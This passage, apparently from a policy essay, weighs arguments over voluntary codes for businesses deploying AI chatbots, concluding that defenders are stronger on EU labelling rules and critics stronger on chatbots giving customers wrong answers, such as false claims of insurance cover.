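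The two sides disagree mostly about what would happen without the code. If a government would otherwise pass and enforce a good law, a code that delays the law leaves customers without its protection in the meantime. If the government would do nothing, even a weak code helps, provided that no court accepts the paperwork as a defence.

Defenders of the codes have the better case on labelling in the EU, because the law requires it anyway and the code makes it easier to comply. Critics are more convincing on wrong answers, because the practices that deployers adopt first, a policy and a label, do nothing to correct a chatbot that wrongly tells a customer she has flood cover, and vendors' defaults do little more.
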